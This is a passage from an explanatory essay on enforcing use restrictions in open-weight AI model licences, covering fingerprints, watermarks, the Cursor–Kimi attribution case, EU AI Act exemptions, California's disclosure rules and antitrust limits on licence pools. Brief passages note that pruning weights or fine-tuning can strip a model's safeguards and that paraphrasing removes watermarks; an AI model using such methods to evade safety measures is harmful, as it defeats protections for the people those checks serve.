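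A recruiter who ranks job applicants with a relabelled model has no way of knowing that the original licence forbids discriminatory effects. If she had seen the rule, she might have chosen another model or checked the rankings. Missing terms are therefore more likely to increase misuse by people who would have followed them than by spammers.

### How common restrictions are

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, the source of the 12% figure for RAIL licences, surveyed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. McDuff and colleagues report 12.1% for RAIL licences and 61.5% for open-source licences. These must be shares of the almost 650,000 models with a licence, because the two groups would otherwise total about 1.25 million models. Roughly 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, under 5% of the 1.7 million.

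Jewitt and colleagues got a higher figure, probably because they sorted licences differently. They found AI-specific licences on 19% of 605,367 models with licence information in April 2025. Both counts weight an abandoned experiment and a model with millions of downloads equally. Restrictions are more common among the most popular models, and Chae and colleagues found a use policy for 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded.

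McDuff and colleagues argue that developers now have good tools for writing restrictions but hardly any for finding out whether users follow them. Software companies have long used scanners to detect open-source code in products. A scanner could also detect a restricted model, but it could not show whether a clinic was using the model to summarise notes or to make diagnoses without supervision. The team suggests public forums where people can report violations, as programmers already do for open-source licences. Large companies may be able to investigate such reports, but a university group that has released one model probably can't. The team has an interest in making RAIL licences work, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to enforce.

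McDuff and colleagues also expect that developers without such tools may try to make the model itself bad at forbidden tasks. This is hard with open weights. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident.

### What fingerprints can prove

A fingerprint is a hidden feature that identifies a model. Before release, the developer might train the model to answer a meaningless secret phrase with a strange reply. If another company's chatbot gives that reply, the company is almost certainly running the model or a modified version of it. Other methods need no preparation. Han and colleagues describe research that infers a model's ancestry from similarities between weights, and a newer technique that compares only the models' behaviour, so the investigator doesn't need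 the weights.

A match proves that the suspect model descends from the developer's. It can show that a product uses the model without displaying the required name, or that an uploader has relabelled someone else's work. But anyone may download an open-weight model, so a match alone doesn't show that a company has broken the licence. To test for a match, the developer must be able to send the suspect model a question, which it can do with a public chatbot but not with a copy on Ana's laptop.

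Fingerprints have technical limits too. Once the developer reveals the secret phrase in a dispute, other companies can block it. The phrase would probably not appear in a model trained only on the original's answers, although OpenRAIL-M's restrictions cover such models. Comparing behaviour might detect such a model, but two models can also behave alike because they were trained on similar data.

### What watermarks can prove

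A watermark marks the output instead of the model. In a typical design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the program makes the model slightly more likely to pick words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

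A count of favoured words is stronger evidence in a longer text. If 70% of the words in a 200-word message are favoured, that is 140 words, which ordinary text would reach by chance less than once in a hundred million messages. In a 20-word threat, 70% is 14 words, which about 6% of ordinary messages of that length would reach. A watermark could therefore help to identify long machine-written articles or a spammer's whole output, but it is weak evidence about a single short threat.

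Open weights make watermarks easier to avoid because the program that chooses the words usually applies the watermark, and Ana can use a different program. Developers of image generators can train a mark into the weights, but a user may be able to remove it by further training. Paraphrasing a marked text can also remove its mark. Henderson and Lemley cite a paper arguing that strong watermarks for language models are impossible.

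Even a perfect watermark identifies only the model, not the person who used it. In the earlier dispute, Ana claimed that her former partner had made the abusive messages with the same model. A watermark would confirm only that the model wrote them, which neither disputes. A developer could put a different mark in each downloaded copy, but the licence lets Ana share hers, so the mark would show only who first downloaded it.

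Henderson and Lemley explain that California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the system's ability to put a hidden mark in its output. Engineers can at least test whether a system has lost this ability, whereas they have no such test for harassment.

### What developers have enforced

The best-known enforcement campaign targeted copying rather than misuse. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, a week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

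GitHub (2023) published one of Meta's notices, dated 20 March, and applied it to 403 repositories because Meta had alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original. Sites usually remove material after such a notice to avoid liability, so no judge had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in anything in the repositories. The notices made the files harder to find, but people who had already downloaded LLaMA kept it.

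In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued to enforce its terms of use for an AI model. Some developers had suspended accounts on their own services or threatened to enforce their terms, including against researchers whose results they disliked. Most licences for open image generators forbid harassment in terms that cover sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people were breaching those terms by making such images. When the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that produced them in 2024, the developers of the models did not file their own suits.

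Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains this, since the companies are among the world's largest. They point instead to the weak legal case and to a conflict of interest. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, so a court victory for their own terms could help those websites sue them. Another reason may be that a company gains little for itself by stopping a harasser and would lose a lot if the court ruled that it owns no rights in its weights. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before they enforce rules on responsible use.

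No developer appears to have sued over a use restriction on open weights since then, and the most prominent licence dispute of 2026 was about attribution.

### The Composer 2 dispute

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. Its announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the final model.

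Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence requires very large products to give credit. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an article from a marketing agency, gives the thresholds as 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor announced in late 2025 that its revenue was running at over $1 billion a year, far above the revenue threshold. Under the public licence alone, Cursor would probably have had to display Kimi's name.

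The public licence may not have been the one that applied. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Robinson also said Cursor was following the licence. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded in a post quoted by Dataconomy that "it was a miss" not to mention the Kimi base. Nobody has published the partnership's terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they removed the duty to give credit. No court or arbitrator found a breach, and Moonshot did not allege one in its statement.

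*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's successor model, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5.

Detection worked here because Cursor had a public product, curious users and a reputation to protect. The company acknowledged the model's origin within days of the launch, so termination wasn't needed. The case is little guide to misuse by spammers, who don't announce product launches. It also shows that someone who reads only the public licence may accuse a company of breaking terms that a private agreement has replaced. The notice in the revised termination clause gives the licensee a chance to produce such an agreement before its licence is terminated.

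### Model hubs

Hugging Face and similar sites can make people accept a developer's terms before they download the files. Each person then has a contract with the developer, which makes this the nearest thing to AV1's direct licensing that doesn't depend on a right in the weights. Jewitt and colleagues recommend contracts or restricted access to rights holders who need their terms followed, because the labels get lost downstream. But the first LLaMA release had a stricter gate than most, and its weights leaked within a week. Ben can also avoid the gate by downloading a copy that Ana has uploaded elsewhere.

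Hubs could do more about those copies. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show an original model's licence beside the licence of each later version, and to warn users when the two conflict. The Han team's software already traces such conflicts for models that declare their ancestors. A hub could add the missing licence text itself, or ask the uploader to correct the label before publishing. If a model's ancestors are undeclared, the hub could compare its weights with those of well-known models.

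Hubs are poorly placed to judge misuse because they can see who downloads a file but not what they do with it. A busy hub may also remove material on one side's word, as GitHub did with 403 repositories, some of whose owners may have had a good defence. Developers should therefore ask hubs to act on their own only when anyone can check the breach, such as a missing licence text, and to act on alleged misuse only after an arbitrator has ruled.

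### Cloud hosts

Companies that host models for customers are better placed to find misuse. A host has its customers' payment details, can see their prompts if it keeps records, and can close an account the same day. Hosts matter most for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run at home. They also have a reason to act on misuse, because they want the developer's next model on good terms.

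K3's licence already requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement. A developer could use such an agreement to require hosts to forbid harassment and spam, investigate complaints and keep relevant records during a dispute. The host would have a contract with the developer, and every customer would have one with the host, so nobody would need to show that copyright protects weights.

Such a clause should not require hosts to read every prompt. Henderson and Lemley warn that monitoring can expose confidential information, and a hospital may have chosen its host because the host promised not to read its prompts. A host could instead act on complaints, or on signs that don't require reading prompts, such as thousands of near-identical requests from a new account.

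The spam company might then move to another host. K3's rule exempts smaller companies, so a small host would have no agreement with the developer unless the licence set a lower threshold for misuse terms. With an MIT-licensed model, no host needs an agreement. If Ana runs a small model on her own laptop, no host is involved, so her former partner would do better to complain to the police or to the service that delivered her messages, which can close her account whatever model she used.

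## Checking the licence against open-source definitions and public law

A list of forbidden uses can change a model's legal status as well as its users' duties. Companies and public bodies often have special rules for open-source software, and the European Union exempts some open-source models from parts of its AI Act. But people disagree about whether a licence that forbids harassment or malware counts as open source.

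### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) judges a licence by what it lets users do. Its definition, in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, lists four essential freedoms. The first is to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose", and the others concern studying, changing and sharing it. In the FSF's view, the user's purpose matters rather than the developer's, so a ban on malware makes a licence non-free just as a ban on commercial use would.

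Stallman gave practical reasons against use restrictions in a 2012 essay. A computer system combines many programs, and if each author forbade something different, users could not keep track of the rules. He also thought restrictions would fail against the worst offenders, since a state that tortures people would ignore a licence that forbade it. The first argument is weaker for AI because most products use only a few models, but it applies to merged models like the one with 19 ancestors. The second applies directly to the anonymous malware writer.

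According to passages quoted by Slashdot, the FSF criticised the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) in April 2026 for not requiring developers to provide what users need to control their own computing, such as the training data and source code. It also described the licences' moral restrictions as a disguise for unethical marketing. *RAIL*, a summary reposted by wxie (2026), urges people who want software to reduce social injustice to oppose limits on its use. The complaint about missing data and code is fair, but it applies equally to most models under the MIT licence, which has no use restrictions.

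The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, reaches the same result by a different rule. Its 1998 definition does not let a licence restrict anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. According to the OSI's explanatory note, this rule is meant to keep out licences that prevent commercial use. A ban on harassment falls outside that aim, but the rule itself is not limited to commerce. Another rule forbids discrimination against persons or groups. In 2023 the OSI said that Meta's Llama 2 licence was not open source, citing both its limit on commercial users and its list of forbidden uses.

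The OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also publish the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A licence that bans harassment fails this definition, as do weights under the MIT licence if the developer publishes nothing about the data.

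### The case for restricting use

According to the website of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, people who release code, data or algorithms may have to give up control over how others apply them. This creates a moral dilemma and can make researchers reluctant to share their work. On this view, a licence with use restrictions would let them publish without approving every use.

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes OpenRAIL licences as balancing open access with responsible use. When BigScience released BLOOM, it acknowledged that the model's licence did not meet the OSI's definition of open source. Its disagreement with the OSI is therefore mainly about whether authors should be able to restrict use at all, rather than about what "open source" means.

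Some programmers want the same power over ordinary software. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes a movement, led by Coraline Ada Ehmke, that would keep most of the traditional freedoms but limit use for unethical purposes. Few projects have adopted the movement's licences.

The argument for RAIL is strongest when the developer would otherwise keep the model private. A hospital research group might publish a diagnostic model only if it could forbid unsupervised use, and a restricted model is more useful to other hospitals than no model. The argument is weaker for general chat models in 2026, because several strong ones are already available under MIT or Apache 2.0.

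Some officials also want use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* quotes PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, as preferring highly open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". The FSF and the OSI would say that such a model isn't free or open source, however much of it the developer publishes.

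A developer who adds restrictions should therefore avoid the term "open source" and call the result an open-weight model with use restrictions. The developer should also expect some companies to exclude the model because their purchasing rules accept only OSI-approved licences.

### Why AV1's lawsuit clause causes no conflict

The same objection does not apply to the AV1 licence, because clause 1.3 does not limit what anyone uses AV1 for. A bank, a film studio and an army may all compress any video they like, and each loses its licence only if it sues over patents in AV1.

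The clause also protects the freedom that the FSF and the OSI care about, because a successful patent suit could stop other people from running the software. Someone who uses a model to harass people does not stop others from running it. Both organisations accept Apache 2.0, whose patent licence terminates under similar conditions. The FSF considers Apache 2.0 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL, partly because of that patent clause, but compatible with version 3.

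A lawsuit trigger can still be controversial if it covers too many kinds of lawsuit, as with OpenMDW's copyright trigger. But the trigger's critics dispute which lawsuits should count, and OpenMDW lets people use the model for any purpose.

### What a restriction costs under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of 27 July 2026), every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their products.

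Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence, if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Article 54 excuses these providers, when based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's exclusion of open AI "largely formal" because the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

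The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission generally does not treat a model trained with fewer than 10²³ calculations as general-purpose. The wording of a licence therefore affects these duties mainly for models between the two thresholds. Developers of models above the higher threshold have no exemption under Article 53(2) to lose by adding use restrictions.

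For models in between, the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) give the best indication of which terms forfeit the exemption. They start from a strict rule that people must be able to use the model with no restrictions except duties to credit the developer and to distribute it under the same or comparable terms. They then list four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
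- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses

Llama's limit on user numbers fits the third example, and Kimi K3's separate agreement for large hosting companies probably fits the fourth. The Commission also excludes models whose developers charge for access, or let academics use them for free but charge businesses.

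Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence must generally permit any purpose, but the developer may reasonably rule out uses that would put public safety, security or people's fundamental rights at significant risk. Each limit must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. The Commission therefore accepts some licences that the FSF and the OSI reject.

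This safety exception is hard to reconcile with the rule that a licence may contain no restrictions beyond credit and distribution terms. The natural reading is that the exception qualifies that rule, since it would otherwise have no effect. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "free and open-source" more strictly.

### Testing the draft licence

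The revised licence drafted earlier forbids harassment, spam, malware and medical use without supervision by a qualified clinician. The table compares these bans with some other common terms. The last column applies the Commission's guidelines, which do not discuss most of these terms individually.

| Licence term | FSF and OSI definitions | EU open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Licence ends if the user sues over patents in the model | Compatible | Probably compatible |
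| Include the licence with every copy | Compatible | Compatible |
| No malware for attacks on others | Incompatible | Probably allowed for safety |
| No medical use without a clinician | Incompatible | Probably allowed, if the rule covers only risky uses |
| No harassment | Incompatible | Arguable, and better with a precise definition |
| No spam | Incompatible | Doubtful |
| No commercial use | Incompatible | Forfeits the exemption |
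| Separate licence above a number of users | Incompatible | Forfeits the exemption |

The ban on malware is the easiest to justify because malware threatens security. Harassment can violate a victim's privacy and dignity, which are fundamental rights in the EU, but a ban that doesn't define harassment is not an objective criterion. Spam is mostly a nuisance, so the developer would struggle to show that it poses a significant risk to public safety. Since one unacceptable term can disqualify the whole licence, a developer that wants the exemption should drop the ban on spam and leave spam to existing law.

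Some RAIL clauses would face the same problem. The licence generator's optional ban on academic dishonesty has a worthwhile aim but does little to protect public safety. OpenRAIL-M's ban on breaking any law, however minor, is probably too broad to be proportionate.

How a developer collects agreement to its terms also matters. The guidelines allow reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, if these do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But if a developer requires personal data in exchange for access, the Commission treats this like charging a price, unless the developer uses the data only for the security of the model and makes no commercial gain from it. A form that asks for a name and email address to enforce the licence might pass, but not if the developer adds the address to a marketing list.

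People who modify a model may take on these duties. As a rough test, the Commission treats them as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, as Cursor said, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the original, far above the threshold. Such a company can use the open-source exemption only if its own licence qualifies, so restrictions that the original developer makes it pass on could make it lose the exemption too.

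A developer outside Europe can also use a licence to avoid the duties. If the licence clearly excludes the EU market and another company still builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission will treat that company as the model's provider. MiniMax's H3 licence excludes the EU and may have this effect.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the exemption in place. Losing the exemption would inconvenience a company the size of Meta, which already documents its models, but a university group might have to pay lawyers to prepare documents for a model that earns nothing.

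Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists other exemptions, including one for AI systems under free and open-source licences. That exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so it probably would not help the medical software company. The Commission's explanation of acceptable restrictions concerns models, and a court might not apply it to finished systems.

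### California's rule for licensees

In Europe, a licence's wording affects which public duties a developer has. California goes further and tells developers what to do when a licensee breaks a particular rule. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires generators of images, video and audio to put a latent disclosure in their output, a hidden mark that identifies the system and the time of creation. The duty does not cover text, so it would not help with Ana's threatening messages.

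Lawmakers have changed the licensing rules since Henderson and Lemley described them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. According to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, the version that took effect that day contained three linked duties:

- The developer had to require by contract that licensees keep the system able to add the hidden mark.
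- A developer that knew a licensee had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering it.
- The licensee then had to stop using the system.

This was the closest any statute had come to an automatic termination clause for AI models, but it lasted less than two months. SB 1000 replaced it on 30 September 2026, effective immediately. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), the developer no longer has to include a contract term, but must tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.

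A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system, or stop using it and making it available, and to report which it has done. If both sides use all their time, the licensee's deadline falls seven days after the developer's discovery. The developer must report the licensee to the state's Attorney General if it gets no report or the report shows that the licensee has done neither.

An earlier draft of the bill would have kept the compulsory contract term and cut the time for revocation to 48 hours, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers instead let developers give notice, so that a licensee can correct a mistake. The GPL changed in a similar way between versions 2 and 3.

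SB 1000 also extended the Act to more developers. The Act used to apply only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It now applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system that the public can use in California, including a small team that publishes an image model. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a developer, so one that ignored a known breach for 30 days could owe $150,000.

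For open weights, the statute's most useful feature is that it requires the licensee to stop using the system. This duty covers copies and modified versions, and it does not depend on copyright in the weights. A developer that could not get a court to make a licensee delete a text model would be in a much better position if the licensee had disabled the hidden mark in an image model.

But the developer can send a notice only if it knows who the licensee is, and the Act expressly does not require it to monitor or investigate anyone. An anonymous user who removes the mark on a home computer will probably never receive a notice.

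A drafter can fit the California rules into the revised licence with one more paragraph:

> (k) If the Model creates images, video or audio, the Licensee must keep the Model's hidden disclosures working where the law requires them. If the law sets a shorter deadline than paragraph (b), the shorter deadline applies.

The draft gives licensees 30 days to correct a breach, which would have conflicted with the duty to revoke within 96 hours under the old version of the Act. Under the current version, the developer can send the statutory notice and let the licence continue while the licensee fixes the problem. The notice is also dated and concerns something engineers can test, so among rules of conduct, this one has the trigger most like the filed lawsuit in AV1's clause.

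From 1 January 2027, under the 2025 amendment, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not add the required marks. SB 1000 did not change that section. Hugging Face and similar sites will therefore have a reason to remove modified image models that don't add the marks, even if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. They probably don't have to test every upload, because the rule covers only knowing violations.

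### Statutes or private terms?

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave that to developers' terms. The California Act partly does this, because elected lawmakers chose the rule and public lawyers enforce it. Developers pass on information and may end a licence, but they do not decide what counts as misuse.

The EU has since done something similar for sexual images. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such images, or if they are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A user breaks it only by using the system to generate such images.

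Licences for open image generators had banned such pictures for years, and no developer had sued anyone over them. A public authority can act without owning the weights or having a contract with the offender. But the AI Act's rules for users do not apply to private, non-professional activity, so someone like Ana would usually face her own country's criminal law instead.

Statutes have weaknesses that private terms can sometimes cover. California rewrote its rule for licensees within two months of its taking effect, and a developer that had copied the old wording into its licence would already need to change it. Governments also pass bad laws, so a licence that forbids every illegal use can harm journalists. A developer may know about a weakness in its own model long before any legislator does, for example if it has tested a sound classifier on too few voices. That is a good reason for a specific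 private term, but a much weaker reason for each company to write its own rules on harassment.

### When a joint licence becomes a boycott

A single developer may usually choose its customers. In the pool described earlier, ten developers would all end a user's licences after a ruling in favour of one of them. This is riskier under competition law because competitors would be agreeing whom to refuse, which is known as a joint refusal to deal or a group boycott.

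The risk begins when competitors promise each other to impose the restrictions or to refuse the same users, and it grows if they also agree on commercial terms. Using the same licence text does not create it by itself. Thousands of developers use the MIT licence without agreeing on anything with each other, and companies can help to write a common text, as several did with OpenMDW, if each remains free to use another.

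In 1941 the US Supreme Court held that a boycott run by the Fashion Originators' Guild was unlawful. The Guild's members, who made women's clothes, had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild employed investigators, ran tribunals to judge whether a dress was a copy, and told its members which shops had not cooperated. The Court added that the Guild could not have justified the boycott even if copying designs had been illegal in every state. A pool would look rather similar if it used its own arbitrators to decide who had misused a model and then made every member refuse that user.

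The Court later became more cautious about condemning such arrangements automatically. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Court held that the retailer could not rely on the automatic rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. Otherwise, a court would have to weigh the actual effects on competition.

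Expulsion from a model pool deters the spam company only if the pool contains nearly every model good enough for the company's work, but such a pool would have market power. A small pool is legally safer, but the company can use a model from outside it. AV1's members face a milder version of this problem, since their patents are valuable together but a company can still choose another format. The European Commission closed its inquiry into AV1 without deciding whether the arrangement was lawful.

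Good motives would not be a sufficient defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding led to unsafe buildings. Defendants in American antitrust cases may argue that an agreement helps competition or does it little harm, but not that competition itself is bad for safety. A pool should therefore argue that expelling someone who creates malware for attacks barely affects competition, not that safety matters more than competition.

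That argument works only if the pool expels people for harming others. If the common terms also forbade training rival models, members could expel their own competitors, and a court would have good reason to suspect that this was the purpose of the ban.

The pool would be legally safer if its members did not promise to act together. An arbitrator could publish a ruling, and each developer could then decide for itself whether to end the user's licence. Some would do nothing, which would weaken the threat, but a developer that decided independently would not be taking part in a boycott. A private understanding that everyone would follow the rulings would bring back the boycott risk.

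European competition law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the restrictions go no further than necessary. Companies normally have to assess for themselves whether an agreement qualifies. A short list of serious offences, an independent arbitrator and a right of appeal would help members show that the pool was proportionate.

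### What antitrust relief would change

People working on AI policy have spent part of 2026 debating whether developers need antitrust relief to cooperate on safety. For a licence pool, the answer depends on what kind of cooperation the relief covers, and American law already has examples of relief for different kinds.

A 2015 cybersecurity law allowed companies to exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Similar relief for AI might let developers share reports of misuse or ways of detecting it, but would not by itself let them agree to refuse a customer. An older statute protects joint research and standards work by requiring courts to weigh the benefits of that work and by limiting damages for projects that notify the government. The statute mostly excludes agreements about how participants market or distribute their products, so it probably would not cover a joint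 termination clause.

A broader exemption could protect the pool, but it could also protect large developers that used safety rules against smaller rivals. Lawmakers could limit this danger by covering only a published list of serious harms, excluding bans on competing models from the exemption, and requiring an independent decision before anyone lost a licence.

Official guidance would be a smaller step. The US Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and state whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 1997 it said it did not then intend to challenge a patent pool for MPEG-2, an earlier video format. The pool used an independent expert to check which patents were essential, and its members could still license their patents separately. If a licensee sued a member over certain patents and refused to license them on fair terms, that member could withdraw its own patents from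 the licensee's deal, but the other members' patents stayed in it.

A model pool could follow that example by having each developer end only its own licence. A favourable letter would not bind European competition authorities or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses under American antitrust law.
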